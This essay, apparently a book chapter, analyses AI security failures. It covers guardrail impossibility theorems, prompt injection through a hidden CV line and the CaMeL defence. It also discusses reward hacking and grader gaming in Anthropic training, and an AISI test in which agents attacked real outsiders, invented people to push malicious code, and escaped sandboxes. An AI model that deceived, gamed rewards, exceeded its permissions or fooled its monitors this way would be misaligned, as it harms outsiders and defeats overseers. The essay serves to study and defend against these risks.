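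Most successful attacks on models are of a kind defenders have already described, so they are not new in the strict sense. But each attack may use new wording that no existing test covers. In ordinary software, once people understand a kind of defect, they can usually state a rule that covers every instance, such as checking the length of data before copying it. Nobody has found such a rule for text that misleads a model. Newstrom's conclusion therefore holds for today's models, even though the attacks are often predictable.

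### Vassilev's theorem

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tried to prove that no such rule can exist. The theorem appeared first in a preprint and then, in 2026, in the technical magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*. It concerns guardrails, the checks that decide whether a prompt (the text someone gives a model) is acceptable.

Let Γ be the set of prompts that a policy forbids. A checker C takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and outputs 1 exactly when T is true and p is a valid proof of it. Vassilev first assumes an ideal system, with no limit on computing power or the length of prompts. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T, concerning the forbidden prompts, such that

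C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The unprovable statement is "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt.

1. Γ is infinite, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So the statement is true of infinitely many prompts in Γ.
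2. Write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It stops at the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement, and outputs that prompt.
3. This program consists of some fixed code and the number n. If n is 1,000,000, writing it down takes 20 bits. If the fixed code takes 5,000 bits, the whole program has 5,020.
4. If the program ever stopped, a program of 5,020 bits would have output a prompt that provably needs more than 1,000,000. That is impossible, so the checker never accepts a proof of any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

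The theorem shows that some facts about the length of programs are unprovable, but it doesn't follow that anyone will have trouble telling whether a prompt is forbidden. For example, a policy might forbid every prompt containing the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, and for some of them nobody can prove how long a program must be to output them. A one-line filter still catches them all. The theorem also applies to a policy that forbids all prompts, which no attacker could evade.

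The second step also assumes that the program can tell which prompts are forbidden, because it must go through all of them up to a given length. A perfect filter could use the same method. One could repair the proof by assuming only a procedure that lists forbidden prompts in some order. But every forbidden prompt would then eventually appear on the list, so the proof still gives no example of one that escapes detection forever.

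A second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. Vassilev is right that there are far too many possible prompts to test one by one, but that doesn't rule out a perfect filter. A rule can cover prompts that nobody has tested, as the filter for "bomb" does for prompts of any length.

NIST's announcement of the paper describes the result as a proof that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules. This may well be true of current models, but the evidence for it is the long record of successful attacks rather than the theorem, just as Pwn2Own's record is the evidence for large programs. Vassilev's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails, limit the damage when a guardrail fails, and aim to make finding an exploit cost more than attackers can spend.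 This last aim treats security as a price, much as Schechter did in 2002.

### What Rice's theorem implies for guardrails

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a more useful result about guards that inspect a model's outputs. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text is forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, every guard that blocks all the forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

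Whether such an algorithm exists depends on the policy. Rice's theorem rules out both a general checker for what programs do and an exact guard against harmful programs. The table gives some of the cases that Amer and colleagues distinguish.

| Policy | Can enforcement be exact? |
|---|---|
| Never output a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| Never output a program that would take a harmful action | No |
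| The same, if every program stops within a number of steps one can calculate from its text | Yes, by running each program for that long |
| Any policy, if outputs have a maximum length | Yes in principle, though nobody may know how to build the guard |
| An agent never takes an action from a fixed list | Yes, if a monitor sees every action and can stop it |
| An agent never sends a text that breaks a policy no algorithm can decide | No |

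Amer and colleagues acknowledge that several of these results are close to known ones. Their theorem validly proves Vassilev's conclusion for programs, but it only applies Rice's theorem and doesn't extend it. It also applies less directly to real models, whose outputs have a maximum length. For those models, mathematics does not settle whether someone could build a practical exact guard.

A guard may make few mistakes in ordinary use even if the policy it enforces is undecidable. Suppose more than 99% of a model's outputs come from a finite list of texts. A guard that passes only the permitted texts on that list never lets a forbidden one through, and blocks a permitted one less than 1% of the time. To build this guard, someone would still have to judge every text on the list.

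Attackers make averages misleading, however. If a fraction α of uses comes from attackers, each succeeds with probability σ, and each success does damage λ, the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. Suppose one use in 10,000 is an attack, half the attacks succeed, and each success costs $100,000. The expected loss is then

0.0001 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $5 per use,

even if the guard never makes a mistake about anyone else's text.

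The row about actions matters most for agents. A monitor can't always work out in advance whether a program will delete a file, but it can stop the deletion when the program attempts it. The monitor needs a list of harmful actions but doesn't need to interpret the text that led to them.

### The old mistake of mixing commands with data

Dai's argument applies most clearly to prompt injection. Suppose a recruiter's program asks a model to score job applications:

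```
prompt = "Score whether this CV meets our requirements: " + cv
```

When a language model screens job applications, an applicant can hide a line in a CV that instructs the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. The program has combined trusted instructions with a stranger's text, as a careless website does when it puts user input directly into a database query (SQL injection). Buffer overflows that overwrite a return address are a related flaw. Software companies had decades of experience with this kind of mistake when they began to connect language models to email and files.

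The recruiter example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, published in December 2025. David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is available. A language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query, because it receives one sequence of tokens and calculates which token is likely to come next, regardless of who wrote the earlier ones.

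Developers can mark which part of the prompt is data, train the model to prioritize the developers' instructions, or try to detect attacks. David C argues that all these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. They make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out. Lists of forbidden phrases are particularly weak, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

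That prediction is plausible for current models, but the reason given for it doesn't prove it. Williams-King and colleagues point out that ordinary processors also keep instructions and data in the same memory. Engineers later added hardware that blocks attempts to execute data. The important difference is reliability, because the hardware enforces the distinction every time, while training only makes a model more likely to ignore a stranger's instructions. Somebody may yet design a model that reliably separates instructions from data.

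David C also says that websites now rarely suffer from SQL injection. This is too optimistic, given that SQL injection ranks second among all reported kinds of weakness. If a mistake with a reliable fix is still that common after more than twenty years, developers are unlikely to do better with one that has no fix.

Prompt injection therefore doesn't fit neatly into either side of the 2002 debate. Anyone who builds agents can read about it, so it isn't a new attack, but nobody has documented a fix, so it isn't a basic defect either. Even under the NCSC's scoring method, it would probably count as forgivable, because the remedies David C recommends mostly involve secure design, which the method rates as hard.

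Nobody knows how to make a language model immune to manipulation, but companies can still make basic mistakes in how they use one. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider can induce to use its special permissions on the outsider's behalf. The documented precaution is to give such a program few permissions. In a simple version of this precaution, a model has only a party's privileges while it is processing text from that party. David C takes this version from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant that reads email from strangers should then be able to do only what a stranger could. A company that lets such an assistant make payments has made a basic mistake.

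### Deciding what to do before reading the data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich developed CaMeL, a system that builds this precaution into an agent. David C counts their paper on it, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), among the first major publications on the subject.

Suppose a user tells an assistant to email the March invoice to an accountant, whose address is in the notes from their last call. An ordinary agent reads the notes and then decides what to do next, so text that a stranger has planted there can change its decision. CaMeL divides the work:

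1. One model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program for the whole task and never sees the notes.
2. A second model reads the notes and returns the address. It has no access to tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before any tool runs, the same software checks the action against rules that people wrote in advance.

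The program from the first step looks roughly like this:

```
notes = read_file("call notes")
address = extract("accountant's email address", notes)
send_email(address, attachment="March invoice")
```

Planted text can't add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the notes. It might still make the second model return the wrong address. The fourth step deals with that. For example, a rule might require the software to ask the user before sending the invoice to anyone who doesn't already have permission to read it.

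A parameterised query works in much the same way, because the database fixes the structure of the request before it receives any untrusted text. David C is right that nobody can apply this remedy inside a current language model, but CaMeL applies it to the program around the model.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. It completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%. The protection therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about a twelfth. For a company whose agent handles payments, this seems a very good trade-off.

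Some jobs don't fit the design. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a client requests by email, no model can write the program without reading the email. Somebody also has to write the rules, and users who get many approval requests may start approving them without looking. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that side channels may leak information, as they did from seL4.

The guarantee covers what the agent does, not whether the text it produces is true. If the recruiter used CaMeL, a hidden line in a CV could still get that applicant an undeserved score, but it could not make the agent send the applicant everybody else's CV if the rules forbid it. Amer and colleagues make the same distinction between blocking a listed action, which a monitor can do exactly, and judging what a message means.

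Within these limits, the design largely answers Newstrom's argument. A filter that stops 99% of attempts will almost certainly let at least one through if an attacker tries 500 differently worded messages and the attempts are independent. A rule that forbids payments to unknown accounts doesn't weaken with repeated attempts, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. Cohen's isolation rule stopped future viruses for the same reason. Both rules make a system somewhat less useful, and they work only if attackers can't bypass them.

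### Break-ins at Anthropic

An intruder who wants an AI company's secrets may not need to mislead a model. In October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security startup, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through software from other companies, used for tasks such as sales and personnel. Cathedral said the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

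Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's AI agents had accessed a limited set of systems but said they never reached its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying unsuccessfully to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic's monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. The two companies disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral followed the rules for such tests.

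Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders cannot apply Christey's tests. The speed is only weak evidence that the flaws were simple, because AI agents can now find subtle ones quickly too. But Cathedral's change of target shows that it did not need a new kind of attack when it could not get through the well-defended software, because it could turn to weaker software connected to the same company. Attackers who could no longer get through browser sandboxes did much the same. Schechter's measure implies that breaking into a company costs only as much as the cheapest route.

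Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the invitation of *The Washington Post*. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he thought the researchers had found a significant problem. Stamos considered outside software a difficult risk for every company, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. This favours Dai's explanation, since companies have known for years that a supplier's software can let intruders in. The business systems and the model weights seem to have stayed separate, which limited the damage whatever the flaws were.

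Two earlier failures at Anthropic are clearer. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had left details of its unreleased Mythos model in a database that anyone could open. In the other failure, the guessed web address let unauthorised users reach the model itself. Both resemble missing authentication, which attackers often exploit, and can be explained without new attacks or the peculiarities of language models.

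### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves who had used one of Binance's internal AI tools took $6.34 billion from the company, a large cryptocurrency exchange. According to the company's account, summarised in Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), the intruders spent months gaining access. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and the internal AI tool as steps before the theft. The interview targeted a software engineer, and *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* (Betz, 2026) reports that the intruders had also compromised an employee's computer.

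Confidence tricks and tampered software are much older than language models. The fake interview resembled prompt injection, because a person with valuable permissions acted on a stranger's false message.

An intruder can hijack an internal AI tool through ordinary theft of an employee's credentials, or through a known attack on models: feeding the tool text that it wrongly treats as an instruction. Either way, the damage depends on the tool's permissions. Dai's explanation therefore fits the Binance theft better than Newstrom's, though better code checks alone would not have stopped the interview.

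*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials after the theft. Those steps shut out intruders who rely on the same access. A limit on how much any one person or tool can transfer would also protect against intruders who get in some other way, because a monitor can recognise transfers exactly. The limit would work as long as the intruder could not also control the system that enforces it.

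## What the security record implies for AI safety

Crocker had proposed arranging life so that leaks do no harm. In 2002 Dai asked how that could work for an uploaded mind, meaning a person's mind copied into a computer and run as a program. A leak would expose the person's thoughts. Worse, an intruder with "root access", the complete control that an administrator has, could change the person's goals and values "through the Internet from across the world". Unlike a theft victim who wants the money back, that person may be content with the new values and not want the old ones restored.

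Computer security is part of AI safety because a well-behaved model stays that way only while nobody tampers with the computers that store and run it. Whatever goals a model has are in its weights, and anyone who can replace the file that holds the weights can change how the model behaves.

Some people argue more broadly that because humans are bad at computer security, they will also be bad at making advanced AI safe, even if no outsider ever tampers with it. "Safe" here mostly means that the system acts as its developers intend, which researchers call alignment. This is an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on *why* people are bad at security. The two explanations from 2002 lead to different arguments.

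### Plans outside the designers' model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, developed the argument that resembles Newstrom's. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* sets it out, starting from a comparison between security and ordinary engineering. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", the two tasks are:

bridge building: ∃ design d such that d stands up

security: ∃ design d such that ∀ attack a, a fails against d

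The second is harder to achieve and, for the reason Herley gave, also harder to confirm. Yudkowsky thinks designers of advanced AI face a similar problem. If they give a system a goal and expect it to pursue that goal in a certain way, they are assuming it can't find a plan that serves the goal better.

AIXI, a theoretical AI design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, picks whatever actions will maximise the number arriving on its reward channel. Hutter imagined that programmers would control the channel and use it to train the system. But Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the channel from the programmers and making sure they never got it back.

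The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would do science and make art. Finding patterns does make data easier to compress, but the system could earn far more reward by arranging for something to encrypt a long stream of zeros, show it the result and then reveal the key. The encrypted stream looks random and can't be compressed until the system has the key, which lets it compress the stream to almost nothing.

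In both cases the system meets its specification exactly, just as Cohen's virus complied with every secrecy rule. Specialists also made these mistakes about their own proposals. If designers can't list the attacks that equally clever people will think of, they are even less able to list the plans available to a system cleverer than they are.

Yudkowsky concludes that the first line of defence should be an AI system that isn't looking for a way round its restrictions, rather than stronger containment. He argues that security capable of stopping a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) from getting what it wants is unobtainable, and that people could hardly tell if they had it.

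The examples show that simple goals can have disastrous best solutions, but they concern idealised agents that maximise one number. An early commenter under the article distinguished the easily defended assumption that a system built to maximise something may maximise it very well from the much more speculative assumption that any impressive result of training may be a hostile superintelligence. The commenter also thought that many proposals for controlling AI would fail for more ordinary reasons, such as making the AI 100 times as expensive to run, and that researchers should first find approaches that could work at all.

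### Safeguards that people leave out

The argument that resembles Dai's doesn't require a superintelligence. *Security Mindset*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum with many discussions of AI risk, draws on more than twenty years of professional work attacking and defending computer systems. Its author tested one organisation every year and each time reported the same cross-site scripting hole. The known remedy is to convert a visitor's text into a form that browsers display but don't run. Instead, after each report, the organisation wrote a more complicated filter to block the attack in that report.

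In the author's experience, the best predictor of an organisation's defect rate was how far its leaders supported security, especially through incentives. One company threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a report of a security defect without fixing the defect. Most companies had weaker reasons to care about security. For example, the share price of the retailer TJX soon recovered after one of the largest data breaches in history.

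If AI companies are like other companies, they will leave out safeguards they know about when they are in a hurry or when the harm would fall on somebody else. This seems right, and it applies most clearly to the precautions around a model, such as limiting who can use it and what it can access. It applies less clearly to the model's values, because companies can't leave out a safeguard that doesn't exist yet. The author adds that the software industry needed many examples of cross-site scripting before people understood the proper fix, and that researchers working on advanced AI may not survive enough examples to learn from.

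The record of web applications doesn't support the post's confident conclusion that, because we can't even secure them, we should expect nothing less than "total annihilation" from an unaligned superintelligence. The post's author found ways to make about 80% of web vulnerabilities impossible for developers to introduce, and Android's memory errors fell by 84% in five years. The record also comes mostly from companies that could survive a failure, so it is weaker evidence of what people would do if they believed that one failure would kill them, though it does suggest that they may be slow to believe it.

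### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope (2023) rejects the analogy altogether in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, arguing that training a model to have good values involves no intelligent opponent looking for flaws. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But a training technique that gives a model good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights a little after each batch of examples, doesn't adapt to defeat the technique.

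Pope agrees that users attack finished models with jailbreaks, and that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. But Pope argues that the possibility of a future misaligned AI doesn't make today's training adversarial, and that a model can be well aligned even if people can trick it. Enough pain or starvation could make any human act badly, and we don't conclude from this that all humans have bad values. Pope thinks it matters more whether a person or a model tries to avoid such situations.

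Pope also argues that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a cryptographic protocol or a rocket. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. They can train two copies of a model on different tasks, add both sets of weight changes to the original, and get a model that is good at both tasks. Doubling a model's size without adjusting anything else usually works too.

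This second argument is weaker than it looks because it concerns average performance. A network with rearranged layers can perform almost as well as before on typical inputs and still fail badly on a few that an attacker would have to search for. OpenBSD similarly performed well for 27 years with a flaw that only a very unusual message could trigger. Tolerance of small errors is therefore reassuring only if no adversary is searching for the inputs that cause failure.

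The 99% argument is better, but it leaves out repetition. If companies train 100 advanced models, each with an independent 1% chance of ending up with bad values, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will, even without an adversary. Developers can tolerate that risk if they can detect a bad model and switch it off, but not if a single one could do irreversible damage.

### Does training search for flaws?

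Yudkowsky's answer to the early commenter, also preserved on Arbital, bears on Pope's objection. Yudkowsky argues that a process that searches hard enough for whatever scores well on X can produce a system that pursues something other than X. Natural selection favoured having descendants, yet it produced people who need technical training even to understand what it selected for. A sufficiently advanced system with the wrong goal might also hide it during training, in which case developers would face an opponent before they released anything.

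Pope replies that evolution is a poor model of training. Natural selection shaped the human genome, which sets up how a brain learns, but it didn't directly train the values a person picks up in life. Modern people like ice cream because eating it rewarded *them*, not because training on prehistoric food went wrong when the surroundings changed. This is a fair criticism, so evidence about how AI models turn out should count for more than evidence about our ancestors.

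Some of that evidence favours Yudkowsky. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. If the grader has a flaw, attempts that happen to exploit it score well, so the model learns to exploit it more often. Researchers call this reward hacking. The process finds flaws in graders and makes the model better at using them, even though gradient descent has no intent to do so.

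Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives examples from the training of Mythos Preview. In February 2026, the company noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the tasks.

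It later ran an experiment to see how much such flaws matter. Researchers trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew a model could cheat on. In later tests, all simulated, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside companies and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The researchers chose flawed tasks on purpose, so the result isn't evidence of how ordinary training turns out, but it does show that a model trained with a flawed grader can learn much more than how to cheat that grader.

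This weakens Pope's distinction between training and security, but it also gives Pope's position some support. Returning to the earlier version was possible because nothing in the training process resisted, and Anthropic found that adding training aimed at good behaviour substantially reduced reward hacking. When developers repair a grader, its flaws don't adapt to the repair. Developers would lose this advantage if a model could recognise the repair and hide what it had learned, so it is important that they notice bad goals before a model can conceal them.

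Most of the flaws behind the trouble were ordinary. When Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks, wrong settings and rewards that a model could hack. By then the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them, the same complaint Newstrom makes about software. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. While a basic defect in ordinary software lets an attacker in, a defect in a training task can become part of how a model behaves. To that extent, the argument from basic defects also applies to a model's values.

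### Proving that an AI system is safe

Even if nobody can list every plan an AI might find, people may be able to prove something about all of them at once. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). People would state the requirements, and a powerful AI would produce a system and a proof that it meets them. A simple checker would refuse to run anything without a valid proof, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote it. Because neural networks are so hard to reason about, Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

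Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), divide such a guarantee into three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

Suppose an AI controls the heater in a tank that must never go above 100 degrees. According to the world model, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees a minute with the heater on and never rises with it off. The controller checks once a minute and turns the heater off at 95 degrees or more. If the heater is on after a check, the temperature was below 95, so it stays below 97 until the next check. A tank that starts below 95 therefore never reaches 97, whatever else the AI does, as long as it can't override the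 rule.

The proof is correct, but a chemical reaction could heat the real tank by 10 degrees a minute, or a faulty sensor could read 80 when the temperature is 99. This is the modelling gap again, and it is much wider outside a computer. A programmer can read the definition of a programming language, but nobody has a comparable definition of a human body or an economy, or can measure every detail of their present state that might affect the outcome. The specification is difficult too, because "does no serious harm to anyone", unlike "below 100 degrees", leaves open what counts as harm, how far into the future to look and who decides.

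Even a computer is hard to model completely. In an Arbital parable, a builder proves that a program answers every password with either "Yep" or "Nope" and locks the machine in a fortress, but the delay before each "Nope" reveals the password, as it did in the TENEX operating system. Arbital also mentions that a program can send radio signals on mobile phone frequencies just by accessing memory in a certain pattern.

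Designers can allow for some of their ignorance. If they aren't sure how fast the tank might heat up, they can assume 10 degrees a minute and turn the heater off at 90, which keeps the temperature below 100 but leaves the tank cooler than it could be. This works because they know which quantity to be careful about. For an AI that advises a government or designs new medicines, the dangerous quantity may be one nobody has thought to include, and a model cautious enough to cover every possibility might rule out everything useful the AI could do.

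Developers can choose to write programs that can be proved correct, so the halting problem, which *Security Mindset* cites against formal assurance, doesn't stop them. Proofs have also become far easier to produce since 2023, as Tegmark and Omohundro expected. The main obstacles now are modeling the world the AI acts in and specifying what it should do. Proofs are therefore most promising for the systems around an AI, such as the software that decides which files and networks it can reach, because engineers can describe those systems exactly.

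### The July 2026 test incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned in July 2026 what can happen when that machinery is too permissive. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test, run 122 times with seven models, in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks.

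In ten of these runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

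One can read this as a failure of foresight. AISI wrote that it hadn't expected agents to use the internet against real people, and that it had never before seen this kind of deception arise so clearly without prompting. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Separate runs were now connected through a public website, a good example of a plan outside the designers' model.

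The safeguards that were missing, however, were mostly familiar ones.

| What contributed | Was there a known safeguard? |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted internet access | Yes. AISI used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations |
| Nobody monitored the runs live | Yes. General security monitoring did catch the traffic, but only afterwards |
| Some instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution | Yes. Testers can check beforehand that a task is solvable |
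| The instructions didn't rule out acting against outsiders | Yes, though AISI had thought it unnecessary for models trained to behave well |
| The model was willing to harm outsiders to finish a task | No reliable one |

AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Other testers commonly used similar settings, so the mistake easily passes Christey's test of precedence. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by the start of October AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its evaluations. These changes took about two months of work and required no scientific discovery.

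A system told to break into computers, with its safeguards off, should be able to reach only the sites it needs. Following that rule would have prevented the attack, even if nobody had foreseen the invented people. The containment failed because of a lapse in basic practice, so Dai's explanation fits it better than Newstrom's.

The last row of the table is different because a better network rule would have kept Mythos 5's behaviour away from the public but wouldn't have changed it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar but less marked results in other companies' models.

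Even this was partly foreseen. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security, along with the model's biased reasoning and its willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had described the last two faults in earlier reports on its models. But in an assessment of four separate incidents during another partner's tests, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its checks before release gave no warning of faults this severe. It had never tried a test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that the setting was simulated with signs that it was real.

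Anthropic had first called three of those incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that their surroundings were simulated. It reversed that judgement after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, concluding that the models had been reasoning towards a convenient answer. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, so further training seems to help but has not yet solved the problem.

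AISI and Anthropic were judging their own work, but each acknowledged the fault on its own side, which makes their shared diagnosis more believable. AISI could have gained by blaming the model, and Anthropic by blaming the open internet connection. In October, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

Basic containment won't always be enough. Anthropic mentions a disclosure by OpenAI that its models escaped from a sandbox during an evaluation by using an unknown vulnerability. The testers had sealed the sandbox, a precaution that AISI left out. The vulnerability may well have been of an old kind, so the escape isn't clearly a new attack in the strict sense.

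For this reason many people who work on AI safety now favour several layers of protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the field as increasingly adopting this approach, since every alignment technique may fail under some conditions. As with Sandberg's ten layers, the benefit depends on the layers failing independently, and Anthropic found a case where they wouldn't. Its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the most serious of its four incidents because the model's argument that it was in a simulation also persuaded the monitor. A limit on network traffic doesn't have this weakness, because it works the same way whatever the model's reasoning contains.
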